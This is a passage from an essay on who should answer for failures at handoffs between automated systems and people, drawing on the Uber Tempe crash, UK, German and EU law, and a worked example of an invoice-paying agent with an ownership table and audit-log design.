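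| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to handle emergencies. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving so the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video.

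Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. These findings do not establish legal fault, because the NTSB does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

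In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in the death of Herzberg, the woman hit by its self-driving car (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The company had already settled with her family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (LAist, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

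### The case for holding the operator responsible

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber had given her three weeks of training and banned operators from using phones. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and she could have braked at any moment. Choosing to watch a show is also different from losing concentration. It is hard to see what protection a person paid to watch provides if she never has to answer for not watching.

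This is a strong argument, and Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's definition very well, because she had a real chance to prevent the crash. But people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber relied on one person's attention for hours at a time, removed the colleague who might have noticed a lapse, and disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated for it. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

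Vasquez's lawyers said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was still not watching the road, but her employer's messages would have helped distract her.

It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for not watching, but her failure doesn't make Uber's any smaller, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the outcome better than her conduct, because the only person convicted of a crime had the least influence over how the car braked and how many people were in it.

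### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

A person can fairly answer for what happens at a handoff if she had the authority to stop the action, enough time to judge it, the information she needed, and the competence to use it. Elish's cases support at least two of these conditions. The Therac-25's operators could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it.

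The table applies the conditions to three handoffs.

| Condition | Hub worker releasing a trailer | Driver asked to take over | Clerk asked to approve a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, if she can hold the truck without asking a manager | Yes, she can steer and brake | Only if nobody penalises her for rejecting payments |
| Time | Usually, because the trailer is parked | Doubtful: 5 of 36 drivers on a test track needed more than ten seconds at least once | Depends on how many payments are waiting |
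| Information | Good for tyres, lights and the seal, but not for the driving software | Poor at first, because she was looking at something else | Depends on what the screen shows |
| Competence | Yes, with training in inspections | She has a licence but may be out of practice | Yes, if she still matches some invoices herself |

The hub worker meets the conditions most easily, but only for what she can inspect, such as a worn tyre. She can't answer for a bad merge 200 km later. A driver can answer for a collision if she spends half a minute ignoring a clear request to take over, but blaming her for one that happens two seconds after the request would be much harder to justify.

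An approval prompt is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because it creates a record of consent whether or not the person could check anything. Elish reports that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by clicking the turn signal. The click would show that the driver agreed to the manoeuvre, but not that she had looked at the next lane. In an office, approval fatigue can undermine a clerk's judgement, and mode confusion can leave her without the information she needs, even if the company meant to provide it.

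When a condition is missing, responsibility should pass to whoever could have supplied it. If the payment screen left out the bank account, the person who approved the screen should answer for the payment. If the clerk had 400 payments to check in a day, the manager who set her workload should answer for it. If she had ten minutes and both account numbers in front of her but approved the payment in four seconds, she should answer for it herself.

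### Where British law draws the line

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person in a car that can drive itself but may prompt her to take over. She holds this role while the system is on and she is in a position to control the car but isn't doing so. During that time, she commits no offence through the way the car drives.

The protection ends if the car properly issues a transition demand (a takeover request) and the transition period, the time she has to respond, runs out. The table shows how the Act would treat five situations in which the driving would normally be an offence, assuming a transition period of ten seconds.

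| Situation | Is she protected? |
|---|---|
| The car breaks a traffic law before any demand | Yes |
| It does so five seconds after the demand, while still driving itself | Yes |
| It does so 12 seconds after the demand, and she has not taken over | No, unless the car breached its duty to cope safely with a user who doesn't respond |
| She takes over after six seconds, but a careful driver could not have avoided the result of something the car did earlier | Yes |
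| She takes over and then drives carelessly | No |

Under the rule in the fourth row, handing over control just before a crash does not transfer the blame. The same rule is sensible for any handoff, including one where an agent gives a clerk a payment run it has already damaged.

The user-in-charge keeps her other duties. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, she must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. She may use the car's built-in screen but not her phone. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives.

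The length of the transition period determines when responsibility moves to the driver, but the Act doesn't set it. The Department for Transport asked whether Britain should adopt a minimum like the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157. It noted that a newer draft UN regulation set no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their own figure. Under that approach, a manufacturer would propose when its own customer becomes responsible. Elish describes a similar problem in aviation, where a certified autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the only fault anyone can record is the pilot's.

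The Act also requires a driver who uses this protection in a criminal trial to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. She could hardly do this without the car's data.

None of this protects drivers yet. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, and the government planned another consultation for the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra. The safety principles that the Department for Transport proposed in June 2026 don't cover returning control to a user-in-charge, which the department left to the wider rules. Services with no driver are closer to launch. Companies were testing cars in London and hoped to carry passengers by the end of 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

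### German drivers and manufacturers' promises

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to set rules for drivers of Level 3 cars. A driver may turn her attention away from the road while the system is driving, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals her to. She must also take over without a signal if obvious circumstances should make her realize that the system can no longer work as intended.

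That last duty is stricter than the British approach and less clear in what it requires. A burst tyre would be obvious to anyone in the car, but a police officer waving traffic off the motorway might not be obvious to someone lawfully watching a film. A court would have to decide how much that person should have noticed.

Compensation follows different rules from punishment. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is generally liable to injured people no matter who or what was driving. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to wait for the driver and manufacturer to resolve a dispute.

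Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, and Mercedes made similar statements about Drive Pilot. These promises cover the easy case, when the system is clearly driving. A buyer should ask who is liable in the ten seconds after a takeover request, and whether the company will give her the data in a dispute.

### Custody and inspection at a truck hub

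Responsibility is easier to trace at a hub because it can pass with the trailer. Under US federal rules, a driver may not set off until she is satisfied that the brakes, tyres, lights and other listed parts work. She must also check that the load is secure, unless the trailer is sealed and she has orders not to open it.

A driverless truck has nobody aboard to make these checks, so the company that runs it has to assign them to someone at the hub. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of roadside inspection agencies and trucking companies, has designed an inspection for this purpose. Trained staff carry it out before the truck leaves and at set intervals on the way.

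A clear transfer at the first hub would have three steps. The local driver parks the trailer and records the seal number and any damage. A hub worker checks both and signs for the trailer, which makes the hub responsible for it. After the hub worker has coupled the trailer to the driverless truck and inspected it, the driverless company's control centre accepts it, and the truck may leave. If the hub worker finds a cut seal, she should refuse to sign, because her signature would suggest the seal was intact when she received the trailer.

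When freight that crosses state lines is damaged, US law generally lets the owner claim from either the carrier that accepted the goods or the one that delivered them, without knowing on which leg the damage occurred. That carrier can then recover the money from the carrier that had the trailer when the damage occurred, if the records show which one it was. A company using an invoice agent needs the same arrangement. It should pay the supplier on time, and can work out afterwards whose mistake held up the invoice.

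### Approvals under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

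These duties largely match the conditions for fair responsibility, except that neither article mentions time. "Support" could include time, but a company might formally comply by assigning a trained, authorised clerk who has one minute per decision.

The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Changes agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 is a useful standard for the invoice example rather than a legal duty.

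The Act doesn't specify who pays when an approved action causes a loss. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. New EU product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they provide compensation to individuals for harm such as injury, not to a company that has paid a fraudster.

Courts have said little so far about employees who approve an agent's actions. In the nearest well-known case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had approved the chatbot's answer, so the case doesn't settle how an approval would affect responsibility. In its voluntary 2026 guidance, IMDA asks organisations to allocate responsibility for agents clearly.

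Older rules probably cover most cases. An employer generally has to compensate outsiders for mistakes its staff make at work, so a supplier would claim from the company rather than the clerk. The clerk is more likely to be disciplined under the company's own rules than sued.

### One named owner for each step

Safin and Balta warn that the more independently agents act, the harder it is to trace a decision back to a person. A company can make tracing easier by naming one person to answer for each step and handoff before the agent starts work.

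In the table, Maria is the clerk, Daniel runs the agent and the payment software, Helen is the finance manager, and Priya works in purchasing.

| Step or handoff | Who or what does it | Who answers for it | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Agent | Daniel | Testing the agent on each invoice layout |
| Match it to the order and delivery | Agent | Daniel | Making sure mismatches stop the payment |
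| Assign a budget code | Agent | Helen | Having someone check a sample each month |
| Draft the payment | Agent | Daniel | Showing the amount and account beside the original records |
| Handoff: payment goes to the clerk | Payment software | Helen | Giving Maria enough time and the power to refuse |
| Approve or reject the payment | Maria | Maria | Comparing the amount and account with the records |
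| Release the payment | Payment software | Daniel | Sending exactly what Maria approved |
| Handoff: escalation waits for a clerk | Payment software | Helen | Making sure someone accepts it before the deadline |
| Investigate a changed bank account | Maria | Maria | Phoning the number in the supplier file |
| Decide on a higher price | Priya | Priya | Accepting or rejecting the increase |
| Handoff: invoice returns to the agent | Maria | Maria | Giving the right reason and scope for her correction |
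| File the paperwork | Agent | Daniel | Keeping a complete record |

The agent never appears in the third column, because it can't explain itself to a supplier or bear the cost of a mistake. Daniel answers for whether he tested the agent properly and whether the software stopped the errors it was supposed to stop, but not for every figure the agent misreads.

Companies are most likely to leave out Helen's rows. Without them, a shortage of time looks like carelessness by Maria. Each owner also needs a named deputy, or nobody will be responsible for an escalation that arrives while Helen is on holiday.

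### What the log must record

After a failure, the log largely determines which of these people has to explain it. Shahid and colleagues write that, in ordinary practice, audit logs may show that something happened but not why a person approved it. The log for each handoff should contain at least four things.

| Record | Detail for an invoice |
|---|---|
| Who held control | Every change of owner with its time, including when Maria accepted the invoice |
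| What she was shown | A copy of the screen, with any warnings and the documents she opened |
| How long she had | When the request arrived, when she opened it, the deadline, and how many others were waiting |
| What she decided | Approve, reject, change, decline to decide or no answer, with her reason |

Shahid and colleagues point out that many systems can't distinguish a person who declines to decide from one who never responds. If Maria returns an invoice because nobody has sent her the delivery record, she has done her job, but a log that shows only "no decision" makes it look as if she never responded.

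Suppose she approves a £4,800 payment to a fraudster who posed as Harlow Print. A basic log might contain only this:

> 14:07. Payment of £4,800 to Harlow Print approved by Maria.

A fuller one could tell a different story:

At 14:05, Maria opened the payment. The screen showed the supplier and the total, but the link to the supplier file failed to load. Another 61 payments were waiting, due by 15:00. She approved the payment at 14:07.

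The basic log entry shows only Maria as a cause. The fuller entry also shows Daniel's broken link and Helen's deadline, although someone could still ask why Maria didn't reject a payment she couldn't check. If the screen had instead shown both account numbers and a warning, and nothing else had been waiting, the fuller entry would fairly count against her.

The Tempe data showed that the car gave Vasquez no alert during the second in which it held off braking, but they also contradicted her statement to investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The camera recorded her looking down but not what she was looking at. Five years later, her lawyers and the prosecutors still disagreed about which phone she had been looking at.

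A log can also mislead if it starts too late. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automated system. A log that recorded only who had control when the car hit Herzberg would have shown that a human was driving. The log therefore has to start well before the failure. For an invoice, it should start when the agent first opens the file.

Companies also usually collect far more data about operators than about managers. Investigators could count Vasquez's 23 downward glances in the last three minutes of the drive, but Uber had no record of how often supervisors had checked the videos of operators. Investigators who rely on such data will find the operator's mistakes in detail and may miss the manager's altogether. The company should therefore also log Helen's and Daniel's decisions, such as changing the payment limit, cutting staff or switching off a warning.

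Maria also needs access to the log, for the same reason a British driver would need her car's data. The company should let her see the full entry and add her own account before it decides whether to discipline her. Nobody whose work is in question should be able to edit the log. Shahid and colleagues propose a log that people can add to but not change, with a digital signature on each approval. The signature would prove that Maria approved the payment, but the company would need the copy of her screen to judge whether she had a fair chance to check it.
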